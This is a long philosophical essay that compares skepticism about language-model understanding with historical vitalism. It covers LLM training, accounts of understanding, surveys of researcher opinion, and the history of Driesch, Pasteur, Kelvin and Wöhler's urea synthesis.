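# Is doubt that language models understand a new form of vitalism?

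## The comparison, and what "understanding" can mean

Vitalism was the view that the physics and chemistry of non-living matter cannot fully explain life. Many vitalists held that living things contain a vital force that stones and machines lack. Mechanists held that physical and chemical processes, suitably organized, are enough. Biologists came to agree with the mechanists, and calling someone a vitalist now means accusing them of a well-known mistake.

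The accusation now also comes up in debates about language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions, reason and act; ChatGPT runs on one. These systems hold conversations, write software and solve competition mathematics, but many researchers still deny that they understand any of it. Some people on the other side compare skeptics who say that no text predictor can understand to the vitalists, who said that no mechanism could be alive and lost the argument.

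Philosophers developed the comparison mainly for consciousness, as a reply to people who think no physical account of experience could succeed. The literature on consciousness does not settle whether understanding is enough like life for the same reply to work. Skeptics about language models also disagree about what they are denying, and how well the comparison applies to them depends heavily on what that is.

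### What a language model is

Mechanically, a language model is a very long calculation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes it step by step. The software first cuts a text into tokens, strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments that mean nothing by themselves. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, which we can think of as encoding what the token might mean. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports gear; if "baseball" came up earlier, the animal features may drop out. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software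 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next token.

Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it calculates. Developers feed in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody labels the text or specifies what its words refer to. Earlier networks usually learned one job, such as translation, from examples that people had annotated by hand. It was a surprise that training on prediction alone, with enough data, produces a system that can do a wide range of jobs.

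Developers then train the network further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also have people rate its outputs, and adjust it toward the kind that people prefer. More recently, they have trained models to write out many intermediate "reasoning" tokens before answering, which improves results on logic and similar tasks. Many of the strongest models also take in images, audio or video, which are also converted into tokens.

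So "text predictor" describes the first stage of training better than the finished product. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) calls *base models*, which have gone through only the prediction stage, "lousy conversationalists" despite their latent knowledge. The public ignored the base model GPT-3 but was amazed by its fine-tuned successor, ChatGPT. A skeptic can fairly answer that the later stages still only change which tokens come out. But anyone who argues from prediction training has to explain why the rest of the training makes no difference.

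### Two kinds of doubt

*In-principle skepticism* is the claim that language models cannot understand, however well they perform. *Performance skepticism* is the claim that they do not understand because they fail in ways that understanding would prevent. Many people hold both views, but different evidence bears on each.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues in principle that, because training consists entirely of token prediction, any beliefs a model has would be about statistical correlations between tokens, and any intention it has would be to predict the next piece of text. A person asked for directions to a university thinks about trains and stations and means to tell the questioner something, but on this argument a model does neither. Better directions would not change the conclusion, because the argument does not depend on the quality of the answers.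 Other in-principle arguments rest on something models lack, such as a body, experience or contact with the world. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey of both camps, gives the example that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never had the sensation.

Keller and Eisenmann think the argument from training draws its conclusion too quickly. They point out that evolution's objectives are about as simple as "stay alive" and "reproduce", yet they led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective can therefore produce complicated processing. That seems right, and it means we can't conclude that a model only tracks token statistics because it was trained to predict tokens. It doesn't show that any model has developed more complicated processing, which we can only find out by examining the models.

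Performance skeptics do look at the models. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, did on a test of whether a reader can follow an argument. In one item, the argument is that felons should be able to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The reader then has to choose which statement fits the argument, "car theft is a felony" or "car theft is not a felony." BERT scored close to human level on such items. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer regardless of the argument. When they altered the dataset to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and this case is about as clear as evidence of it gets. But the evidence is about BERT. A later model might pass or fail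 the altered test, and a performance skeptic has to take that result into account.

The comparison with vitalism fits in-principle skepticism but not performance skepticism. Vitalists claimed that no arrangement of ordinary matter would be enough for life, and in-principle skeptics similarly claim that no amount of skill would be enough for understanding. But an eighteenth-century mechanist could deny that a clockwork duck was alive, on the ground that it did not grow or breed, without supposing that real ducks contain a vital force. Someone who says that BERT did not understand arguments, because it was counting "not"s, is in the same position, and the history of vitalism gives no reason to think they are wrong.

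People go wrong when they move from doubting that current language models understand to doubting that any could, usually by listing failures and concluding "never". In a 2026 reply to critics of their work on language models and linguistics, the language researchers Futrell and Mahowald name two habits that encourage this move. The "String Statistics Strawman" is the idea that language models cannot be linguistically competent because they learn statistics from strings, as much cruder programs did before them. The "As Good As It Gets Assumption" treats research on language models as it stands in 2026 as the limit of what it can teach linguists. A similar assumption about understanding would lead people to judge all language models by the failures of this year's. Keller and Eisenmann add that even for a single model, failing a task shows that a capacity is absent only if the capacity is all-or-nothing,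 and most human capacities are not.

### Systems, targets and accounts of understanding

None of this defines understanding. Philosophers often begin with the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, but they disagree beyond that. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options without choosing among them. It treats understanding as a relation in which a system S understands a target T. Anyone who makes a claim about machine understanding should be able to specify both the system and the target.

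S is hard to fill in because it could be any of four kinds of system. A *base system* is a whole class, such as language models built on a certain architecture. A *trained system* is one particular network after training, such as GPT-4. An *embedded system* is a trained system with access to something else while it runs, such as the internet or a person who supplies hints. A *distributed system* is the model and the person taken together, and it may understand something that neither understands alone. These distinctions help show where the slide from "fails" to "never" goes wrong. The BERT experiment tested a trained system, while "language models cannot understand" is a claim about a base system, and no single experiment on a trained system can establish a claim about the whole class.

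T, the target of understanding, needs the same care. It could be English syntax, the meanings of words, a programming language or a grieving patient, and a system might understand one but not another. The right notion of understanding may also change with the target.

Chen and colleagues sort proposals about the relation between S and T into two core accounts. On *model-based* accounts, understanding means having representations, algorithms or other internal properties that capture how the target works. On *ability-based* accounts, it means being able to do things such as predict, solve problems or say what would have happened if things had been different. Either account can include extra requirements. An *etiology-based* requirement is that the system got its internal model or its ability through the right sort of causal connection to the target. A *phenomenology-based* requirement is that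 the system has, or has had, subjective experience.

Chen and colleagues also insist on distinguishing what *constitutes* understanding from what is merely *evidence* of it. Understanding might consist in getting a high exam score, or the score might be a sign of something else that we care about more. People who disagree on that point can agree on every fact about a machine and still reach opposite verdicts on whether it understands. Chen and colleagues designed their main example to show this.

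### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table. It holds a finite list of observations, so many metres after one second, so many after two, and it returns the entry that matches the input. EQUATION has no list. It computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For one second it gives 4.9 metres and for two seconds 19.6. The formula leaves out air friction, which slows real objects down, so EQUATION can be slightly off in cases where LOOK-UP simply repeats what somebody measured. On one imagined assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

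Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which of two programs, LOOK-UP or EQUATION, better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the assessment is at least part of what understanding is, and chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode holds that the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because of how it works inside.

Dr Decode holds the model-based account, which gives the clearest ranking. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, including the fact that twice the time means four times the distance. LOOK-UP contains numbers from which a clever reader could work out that relationship, but the program makes no use of it. So EQUATION understands more, even though it scores seven percentage points lower. The weakness of model-based accounts is that somebody has to say which internal properties count, and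 then find them. Those properties also have to affect what the system does. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan revealed the law encoded in their brain.

On the crudest version of the ability-based account, which is Dr Benchmark's, the program with the higher score understands more, so LOOK-UP wins. Most people who favour abilities, though, care about a general ability, of which any one test is a sample, and so they would also try new cases. For a time of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if nobody has entered a figure for that time. EQUATION generalizes better, so judged this way, the ability-based account agrees with the model-based one that EQUATION understands more.

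That agreement may not hold if the table is extended to cover every time that anyone will ever ask about. Testing new cases would then no longer distinguish the programs, and a strict ability theorist would seem bound to rank them equally, or even to rank LOOK-UP higher for its accuracy. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar case, a machine that mimics intelligence with look-up tables, to suggest that behaviour is not enough. One can reply that no such table could exist for language, because there are far too many possible conversations. That is a good practical answer, but it leaves the philosophical point largely unanswered.

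Ability theorists also have the practical problem that nobody can test every case. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding by an agent's answers to the questions within some range, and acknowledges that any interesting range is too large to check in full. As a partial remedy, it proposes asking for explanations, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked.

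Real models can also score well without capturing the structure of what they predict. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa describes a model that he and his colleagues trained on street directions around Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible street configurations. Chen and colleagues report the same of a system trained on taxi routes. A passenger would be satisfied with that accuracy, but Dr Decode would say that the model does not understand Manhattan, and would have good reason to worry about what happens when a road is closed.

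If understanding requires the right causal history, the ranking depends on facts that the example leaves out. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal tie to particular falling objects, including the effects of air friction. It might then have some understanding of how those objects fall in those conditions, but hardly of gravity in general. We aren't told where EQUATION came from. Its success suggests that real measurements shaped it at some point, and if so, it could have a claim to understanding gravity in general. Two people who rank the programs differently may just be imagining different histories for them.

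This requirement can seem odd for falling objects but more natural in other cases. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. A second Alex, who has never met the therapist, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state. If it seems right to say that the therapist understands the first Alex and not the second, then history matters, because nothing else differs. The same issue comes up in the debate over language models as *grounding*, the connection between words and the things they refer to. Some philosophers argue that a model's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries because the people who wrote its training text had encountered strawberries. Critics reply that a model needs senses of its own, or intentions to communicate.

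A requirement that understanding involve felt experience gives no reason to rank either program above the other, since presumably neither feels anything. It is also hard to see what feeling would add to a grasp of d = ½ × g × t². The requirement is more plausible for understanding love or grief. Even then, Chen and colleagues note, experience might be the only way to *acquire* an understanding of love without being what that understanding consists of.

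### What the accounts do to the comparison

Chen and colleagues wrote their framework for people who build and test AI systems, and the application to vitalism is this report's own. On a model-based or an ability-based account with nothing added, understanding is a *functional property*, which means that whether a thing has it depends only on what the thing does and how its parts interact. A skeptic who accepts such an account and still says a network could never understand has to explain why no arrangement of its parts could have the right internal models or the right abilities. Vitalists had to explain something very similar about matter. There could be a good explanation, and Keller and Eisenmann mention one candidate, that training on correlations may be unable to yield knowledge of causes. But this is a claim about learning, and experiments can count against it.

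A skeptic who says understanding also requires the right causal history is not appealing to anything like a vital force. The two Alexes show how history can matter while every internal fact stays the same, and having met one person and not another is a physical fact. A skeptic who says understanding also requires experience moves the argument to consciousness, where philosophers first developed the comparison with vitalism and where their objections to it apply. So the charge that skeptics are the new vitalists can be fair to one skeptic and misread another, depending on which account of understanding each has in mind.

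Mitchell and Krakauer use a model-based standard. They tie human understanding to concepts, meaning internal mental models that include knowledge of causes, and in 2022 they judged that language models lacked the abilities such concepts support. But they leave open whether statistical correlation on a huge scale might produce abilities "functionally equivalent to human understanding", and whether we should then speak of a new, nonhuman form of understanding, as an ability theorist would.

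### How divided researchers were

The survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), records opinion in the field in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. It asked researchers in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% did not. (Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, but the percentages are based on the 327 who had published recently in the field.) Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The average guess was 49%, so on average they judged the split accurately.

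The question was about possibility, so the 49% is a rough count of in-principle skeptics. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had images or data from sensors and movement. For a fair number of respondents, the obstacle was therefore training on text alone, and the leading models are no longer trained that way. Only 36% thought text-only benchmarks could measure understanding even in principle. Evidently some people believed that a text-trained model could understand language but that no written test would show it, which is an awkward position for anyone who defines understanding purely by ability.

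Philosophers leaned further toward doubt, at least before the current models existed. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 67% of 1,031 respondents said there is no understanding in John Searle's Chinese room, an imagined case in which a person answers in Chinese by following a rulebook. Another 18% said there is understanding.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that comes closest to separating the two kinds of doubt, although its questions were about knowing, not understanding. When asked whether language models know things now, in practice, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. When asked whether they could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists. A good part of the doubt was therefore about the models of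 the day. The sample was small, with about fifty philosophers and forty computer scientists, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

The newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% marked language understanding as something that current models lack. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022. They may be right, but the questions were very different. The 2022 item was about what some possible model could do, while the newer one gave people a list of properties and asked them to tick those missing from current systems. An unticked box is weak evidence that someone thinks models have the property, since 47% of respondents also left embodiment unticked, even though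 ChatGPT has no body. Just 29% agreed that current models are intelligent, and when respondents rated a range of creatures and machines, chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. Age or seniority seems to have mattered too. About 56% of the students called the models intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed.

All of these answers predate the summer of 2025, when language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would judge the systems of late 2026. But in October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model understands what it reads and writes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* traces such disputes to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why better models have not ended them.

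## What vitalists claimed and why many biologists believed them

The word "vitalism" dates from about 1800, when Charles-Louis Dumas, dean of the medical faculty at Montpellier, used it in a treatise on physiology. The views it covers are older, and they differ so much that we learn little about someone's views from the word "vitalist" alone.

### Four kinds of vitalist

Some vitalists believed that living things have a soul in addition to a physical body. The usual example is Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician of the early eighteenth century. A century later, Johannes Müller also held that a soul makes each organism an indivisible whole. The belief evidently did not stop people from doing good laboratory work, since Müller's textbook, which became the leading one in physiology at the time, included detailed chemical analyses of blood and lymph.

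Others proposed an additional force. Johann Friedrich Blumenbach cut up freshwater polyps, saw the missing parts grow back, and in 1781 inferred a "formative drive" in living matter. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius thought a regulative force kept living matter working, and another chemist, Justus von Liebig, wrote of a vital force that acted alongside ordinary chemical forces.

The physicians of Montpellier took a middle position. They described a living body as an indivisible unit with a "vital principle" distinct from both the thinking soul and the physical activity of the organs. This was mainly a view about organization, and it led them to treat disease as a failure of the whole organism, while their rivals in Paris looked for the organ at fault.

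Finally, a biologist could use vital terms as a working assumption, treating growth or regeneration as a basic fact with its own regularities and making no claim about what produced it. Blumenbach, the standard example of a believer in vital forces, came close to this and so may have been more cautious than his reputation suggests. He admitted that the name "formative drive" explained nothing and only labelled a power whose effects he had observed.

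Vitalists who believed in forces made the most testable predictions. If a vital force does physical work, an animal should give out more energy than its food supplies. If only living things can make organic compounds, chemists should be unable to make them from inorganic ingredients, but Friedrich Wöhler made urea this way in 1828. In the 1780s, investigators appointed by the French king tested Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism", a supposed force in the bodies of people and animals. They had a patient hug five trees, one of which a mesmerist had treated, and he fainted at an untreated one.

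It is much harder to say what observation would count against the claim that a soul makes the body a whole. The working assumption predicts nothing by itself, but an assumption doesn't have to. The Montpellier view is somewhere between testable and untestable. It implies that knowledge of the separate organs will never add up to knowledge of the living body, but no single experiment could settle that.

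### Pasteur and the yeast

Fermentation gave vitalists one of their best cases, because it was a chemical change that seemed to need living things. In the 1850s, scientists had two explanations of how yeast turns sugar into alcohol. Charles Cagniard-Latour had noticed that yeast consists of cells that reproduce by budding, and suggested that their growth transformed the sugar. But according to *The Life of Pasteur*, most chemists followed Liebig, who thought the ferment was an unstable organic substance that acted on the sugar as a catalyst.

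The chemist Louis Pasteur argued in two papers of 1857 that living cells cause fermentation, and he had good evidence. On Liebig's view, a fermenting liquid should need some dead organic matter to act as the ferment. Pasteur added yeast to liquids that contained only minerals and the sugar or other material to be fermented. The liquids fermented and the yeast multiplied. All the carbon in the new cells had to come from the material they were breaking down, so Pasteur concluded that the yeast was feeding on it.

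Pasteur also varied the supply of air. When yeast grew in contact with air, it absorbed oxygen and transformed only six to eight parts of sugar for each part of new yeast, by his estimate nearly twenty times less than usual. When he moved the same yeast to sugared water without air, it immediately began to ferment vigorously. As he said, the yeast's nature had not changed, so the difference lay in how the cells were living.

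These experiments show that living yeast ferments sugar and that the amount depends on how the yeast lives. Pasteur went further and claimed that fermentation occurs only in living organisms. This was a reasonable generalization, because nobody had yet produced fermentation without living cells. A chemist could refute it by getting fermentation from a liquid with no cells in it, as Eduard Buchner did in 1897. Pasteur was a vitalist in the sense that he thought some chemical reactions occur only in living things, but his claim did not require any non-physical force.

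### Driesch's sea urchins

The most careful argument for vitalism came from an embryologist who began as a mechanist. In the 1880s embryologists wanted to know how a nearly uniform egg turns into an animal with many different parts. Wilhelm Roux and August Weismann proposed a mechanical answer, in which the egg's nucleus contains a very complicated structure with something in it for each part of the body, and every cell division gives the two new cells different portions of it. The first division might separate the material for the right side from that for the left, and the second might separate upper from lower. By the end, each cell holds only what determines its own type. In *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*, the historian of science Churchill likens Weismann's full version of 1892 to clockwork.

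Roux had evidence for this picture. *Experimental Embryology* (1909), a textbook of the period, lists the half-formed monsters that sometimes occur in nature, the match between injuries to an egg and defects in the embryo, and how often the first division ran along the future midline of the body (in 80% of a small number of eggs). In 1888 Roux reported a direct test. He waited until a frog's egg had divided in two, then killed one of the cells with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo.

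Hans Driesch set out to repeat Roux's experiment in the spring of 1891. He agreed with Roux and expected to confirm his result by a cleaner method, separating the two cells instead of leaving a dead one attached to a live one. He chose sea urchins because their eggs survive rough handling. Kearl describes the procedure in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*. Driesch put about a hundred two-cell embryos in a little sea water and shook them hard for about five minutes. If he shook too early, the embryos came out misshapen, and if he shook too late, the next division had already begun. Each batch yielded only about ten separated cells. After several rounds he had about fifty, of which thirty survived the first divisions.

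At first Driesch's embryos developed as Roux's theory required. A normal sea-urchin embryo of sixteen cells has four small cells, four large ones and eight of medium size. At the corresponding stage, Driesch's had two small, two large and four medium, arranged in a hemisphere, as if a normal embryo had been cut in half. On the evening of the first day, when each had about two hundred cells, he saw the edge of the hemisphere bending inward. By the next morning the hemisphere had closed into a small but complete hollow ball, which was swimming in the dish.

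Driesch still expected half an embryo, with a gut that would appear the following day as a half-tube, well over to one side. Instead he found a whole embryo with a whole gut, and it became a whole larva, normal except for its size.

If the first division had assigned the left half of the animal to one cell and the right half to the other, neither cell could have formed both halves. Driesch then showed that even one of the first four cells could form a whole larva, as could three of the four together. He also pressed eggs between glass plates, so that their first eight cells formed a flat sheet instead of two stacked rings of four. Nearly every nucleus now had the wrong neighbours, so on Roux's theory the larvae should have been badly disordered, but they were normal.

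Roux defended his theory by arguing that an animal needs some way to recover from injury, so each cell might carry a reserve plan for the whole, which the shaking had activated. But this gives every cell the complete plan that the theory said the cells divide among themselves. Roux's frog result was real, but it depended on his method. In 1895 T. H. Morgan killed one of the two cells as Roux had done, and found that the survivor could form a half embryo if he left it undisturbed and a whole one if he turned it over. In some other animals, such as comb jellies, separated cells formed only partial larvae. So Driesch had refuted the theory that division always gives cells different parts of the plan, but he had not shown that every embryo behaves like a sea urchin's.

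### Eight years as a mechanist

Driesch spent much of the 1890s trying to explain his whole larvae mechanically, although people often tell the story as if he became a vitalist when he saw them. As Churchill recounts, Driesch's book of 1894 treated the egg as a chemical and physical machine. He proposed that every nucleus kept a complete set of dispositions for the whole body, and that the material around the nucleus let through only certain chemical signals. The nucleus responded to these signals by releasing substances that changed the cell or its neighbours, which set off further changes.

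He did add that the egg's starting structure looked as though an intelligence had arranged it, and he used Blumenbach's term for whatever had arranged it. When critics called this vitalism, he denied it. He meant only that causal analysis could not explain why the machine had its structure.

Driesch could not fit an experiment from the winter of 1894–95 into this theory. He cut older embryos in two near the equator, after the gut had begun to form. Both halves healed and became small larvae, whose guts had the same three sections as a normal larva's, in the same proportions. On the 1894 theory, signals spread from the ends of the gut and pinch it wherever the tissue is receptive. To keep the proportions the same after an arbitrary cut, the signals would have to weaken and the receptive places would have to move at the same time, by exactly the right amounts. Driesch could not see how a cut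 could cause these changes. In 1899 he announced his support for vitalism in the journal that Roux had founded for the mechanics of development.

### The argument for entelechy

Driesch distinguished what a part of an embryo actually becomes, its *prospective value*, from everything it could become, its *prospective potency*. In a sea urchin the second is much larger than the first. What, then, settles the actual fate of a given cell X? He wrote the answer as

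p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E)

where p.v. is the prospective value, s is the size of the piece that remains after cutting, l is the position of the cut, and E is whatever keeps the proportions right in every case. The experimenter chooses s and l, while E stays constant. The argument is about what E could be, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Any large enough piece of certain embryos, cut in any direction, develops into a whole with normal proportions.
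2. So the fate of a cell depends on its position in whatever piece remains, and the same cell can play many different parts.
3. Nothing outside the embryo can supply the pattern. The sea water is the same on every side, and signals that started independently from the two cut ends would make ends of normal size with nothing between them.
4. The breakdown of a chemical compound cannot supply it either. Bones of very different shapes consist of the same material, so chemical composition does not fix shape.
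5. The only physical explanation left is a machine, meaning a specific three-dimensional arrangement of physical and chemical parts.
6. A machine would have to be present, complete, in every piece that can form a whole. But no machine can be divided at will and have each part remain the whole machine.
7. Therefore E is not a machine or any other physical arrangement. It is a basic factor in nature, which Driesch called *entelechy*, borrowing the word from Aristotle.

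The argument depends most on premise 6, which makes a stronger point than that half a clock does not keep time, because the pieces overlap. For example, a strip of embryonic tissue might be 100 units long, and any piece 60 units long might be able to form a whole. A cell at position 30 is in the middle of the piece from 0 to 60, a third of the way along the piece from 10 to 70, and close to one end of the piece from 25 to 85. If each piece contains a complete machine, that cell has to be a middle component, an off-centre one and an end one. The same is true of every other cell, and of pieces of every other workable length. Driesch thought that a machine whose parts were all alike was absurd.

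His second argument was based on heredity. All the eggs in an ovary descend from a single cell through many divisions, and each egg can still produce a whole animal. If the egg contains a machine, that machine has been split again and again without losing anything. If a second machine built the first, the same problem would arise for the second.

This was respectable reasoning by the standards of about 1900. Driesch had tested a clear prediction of the leading mechanical theory, hoping it was true, and it had failed. He also counted systems with chemical components as machines. He knew that some machines can regulate themselves, but they do it by switching to another course that the builder has provided, and an embryo can be cut in an unlimited number of ways. Nobody had seen a machine that could copy itself. Biologists had only just rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, and nobody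 knew what the hereditary units were made of. Ernst Mayr, a twentieth-century evolutionary biologist who rejected vitalism, thought the vitalists' criticism of the simple machine model was logically impeccable.

But Driesch's argument had a gap, which he had once come close to filling. In 1894 he believed that every nucleus keeps the dispositions for the whole body. If so, each cell could carry the full set of instructions and use the ones that suit its position, rather than having to be a particular component. This is roughly how biologists later answered him. Driesch did consider whether each nucleus might be a machine, but he dismissed the idea, partly because his glass-plate experiment had shown that rearranging the nuclei makes no difference. That is a strange reason, because rearranging the nuclei shouldn't make a difference if they all carry the same instructions. The experiment counts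 against Roux, who thought that the nuclei differed, but not against a machine in every cell. Churchill suspects that Driesch missed this solution because he pictured the nucleus as a uniform mixture of chemicals, with no internal organization that could matter.

Other biologists objected to entelechy. Herbert Spencer Jennings wrote in 1907 that it was no help at all in understanding, and J. W. Jenkinson accused Driesch of inventing unnecessary entities. They had a point, because Driesch's formula can predict where an organ will form in a cut piece only from the normal proportions, which anyone can measure without believing in entelechy. This did not trouble Driesch, because he considered prediction a second- or third-rate aim for science. When an embryo failed to make itself whole, he attributed this to the physical consistency of its material, so such failures did not count against entelechy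 either.

### Lord Kelvin on life

William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, was one of the founders of thermodynamics, and his opinions on life had far more public influence than Driesch's, though he argued for them much less. Thompson's *Life of Lord Kelvin* (1910) quotes the most interesting one, from 1874. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so Kelvin reasoned that if living things were only matter in motion, they could in principle grow backwards, remembering the future and not the past, until they were unborn. He evidently took this as a reason to doubt the materialist view. But the same laws would also allow a broken cup to reassemble itself, so the argument gives no more reason to believe in a vital principle in living things than in cups.

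In 1892 he wrote that life's power to direct moving particles was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". He gave two examples, human free will and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed. In a letter to The Spectator that April, a reader compared this passage with an essay in the same magazine that treated human beings as automata, and advised others to check what passes for science with "the highest authorities".

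Kelvin was not defending the old vital force, and in 1901 he listed "neo-vitalism" among modern follies. He held that food and respiration keep the body warm, and that only physical forces do physical work. Thompson read Kelvin's vital principle as directing energy without supplying any, as a person can steer a process without powering it. The test that threatened the older version does not apply to this one. The botanist William Thiselton-Dyer demanded that a vital principle be measurable like any other force, and Thompson replied that directing a force need not use up energy. Thompson may have been right, but then it is hard to say what anyone should measure to test for such a principle.

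The dispute with Thiselton-Dyer followed a short speech in May 1903, in which Kelvin said that biologists were returning to belief in a vital principle. The zoologist Ray Lankester denied that any modern biologist was doing so. This was an overstatement, since Driesch and several other Germans were returning to it, but they were a minority even in Germany. Kelvin had also ridiculed the idea that atoms could fall together by themselves to make a crystal, a sprig of moss, a microbe or a living animal. He then wrote to *The Times* to withdraw the crystal example, saying that an accidental meeting of atoms was not a bad description of how crystals form but was still absurd for living things.

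In the same letter he recalled asking Liebig, on a country walk some forty years earlier, whether he believed that the grass and flowers around them grew by chemical forces alone. Liebig said no, no more than he could believe that a botany book describing them had grown that way. Yet Liebig had insisted, against Pasteur, that fermentation was ordinary chemistry. So a scientist could be a mechanist about one activity of living things and a vitalist about another, depending on which he thought chemistry could explain.

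### No known mechanism, no possible mechanism

Much of this reasoning has the same form:

1. Living things do F.
2. No known mechanism does F.
3. So something other than a mechanism does F.

F was regrowing a lost part for Blumenbach, restoring the right proportions after any cut for Driesch, and directing matter for Kelvin. Pasteur fits less well, because he had positive evidence that living cells ferment sugar and did not rely on the failure of every alternative. In each case F is something organisms can be seen to do, although philosophers disagree about whether vitalists wanted anything else explained.

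The conclusion follows only if the second premise says that no *possible* mechanism does F, which is a much stronger claim. Kelvin's 1892 article moves from the weaker claim to the stronger one. The word "hitherto" limits his statement to the science of his day, but he also wrote, without that limit, that the phenomena of life "infinitely transcend human science". His retraction about the crystal shows why the difference matters. Atoms falling together sounded absurd until he thought of a case in which physics could account for the result.

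Driesch criticized other vitalists, including some whose conclusions he shared, for failing to rule out a hidden machine, and he designed premise 6 to rule out all machines at once. Such a general argument can succeed. A physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine without examining its gears, because the conservation of energy applies to every arrangement of gears. Driesch had no comparable law, only a list of the physical explanations he could think of and a reason to reject each. His conclusion was therefore justified only if the list was complete and each reason was sound.

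Driesch replied that all science works this way, and that when the known elements fail to explain something, scientists have to introduce a new one. He was partly right. In 1903 no known process could account for the energy that radium gave off, and the explanation did involve something new, inside the atomic nucleus. Kelvin told a visitor that year that science would no doubt solve the mystery one day, but that free will was "a mystery of another kind". Physicists could start from measurements of radium's heat and the rate at which its activity declined. Driesch said that his new agent was not a form of energy, and he gave biologists nothing comparable to measure.

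## How vitalism ended, and what survived of it

Since the 1940s, historians have been calling it a legend that vitalism ended in 1828, when Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory. Many chemistry students learn this story. McGill University's *A Vital Force* gives the strongest version, in which this single experiment destroyed chemists' belief that only a vital force could produce the substances found in living things. In this account, Wöhler heated ammonium cyanate, which came from a mineral source, and obtained urea, which people had previously obtained from urine. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, more cautiously credits the synthesis with "a key role" in vitalism's demise.

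### The urea legend

Wöhler made urea by accident while trying to make ammonium cyanate, a salt, according to Ramberg (2000) in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*. He tried combining cyanic acid with ammonia, and also silver cyanate with ammonium chloride. Each time he got white crystals that did not behave like a salt. He had seen the same crystals in 1824 without recognizing them, and in 1828 he identified them as urea.

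Chemists were most struck that ammonium cyanate and urea have the same composition. In modern notation, the first is NH₄OCN and the second is CO(NH₂)₂. Both contain one carbon atom, one oxygen, two nitrogens and four hydrogens, so they must differ in how the atoms are arranged. Chemists soon named such pairs isomers, and Wöhler told his former teacher Berzelius that he had been looking for a case of this kind.

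Wöhler did raise the question of vitalism, but only indirectly, in a letter to Berzelius. He asked whether his urea was really an organic substance made from inorganic ones, since chemists always needed some originally organic material to make cyanic acid and ammonia. A Romantic philosopher of nature, he wrote, would say that something organic had survived in the ingredients. Ramberg takes this as a sneer at vitalists, whom Wöhler disliked. But in 1944 the chemist and historian Douglas McKie seriously argued that Wöhler had not made urea from scratch, because his ingredients came from organic sources. People who thought Wöhler had driven vitalism out of chemistry, McKie wrote, would "believe anything". Others replied that Carl Scheele had made such ingredients from inorganic materials long before. Historians argued about this for twenty years, but even a synthesis from pure elements would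 have shown only that one compound can form outside a living body.

Berzelius answered Wöhler with jokes about winning immortality through urine. He thought it odd that the salt had so completely lost its character, and he said nothing about vital force. Nine years later he wrote a twenty-six-page introduction to organic chemistry for a new edition of his textbook. In it he described a vital force that lay entirely outside the inorganic elements and was not one of their properties, as gravity is. He did not mention urea. (The historian Alan Rocke argues that Berzelius was not a vitalist in the usual sense, so the phrase may mean less than it appears to.)

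Liebig was more enthusiastic. In 1837 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that Wöhler's production of urea "without the assistance of the vital functions" was one of the discoveries that had begun a new era, and he correctly predicted that chemists would make many similar substances. But he said very little about vital force, and in the 1860s he was still telling Kelvin that chemical forces alone could not make grass grow.

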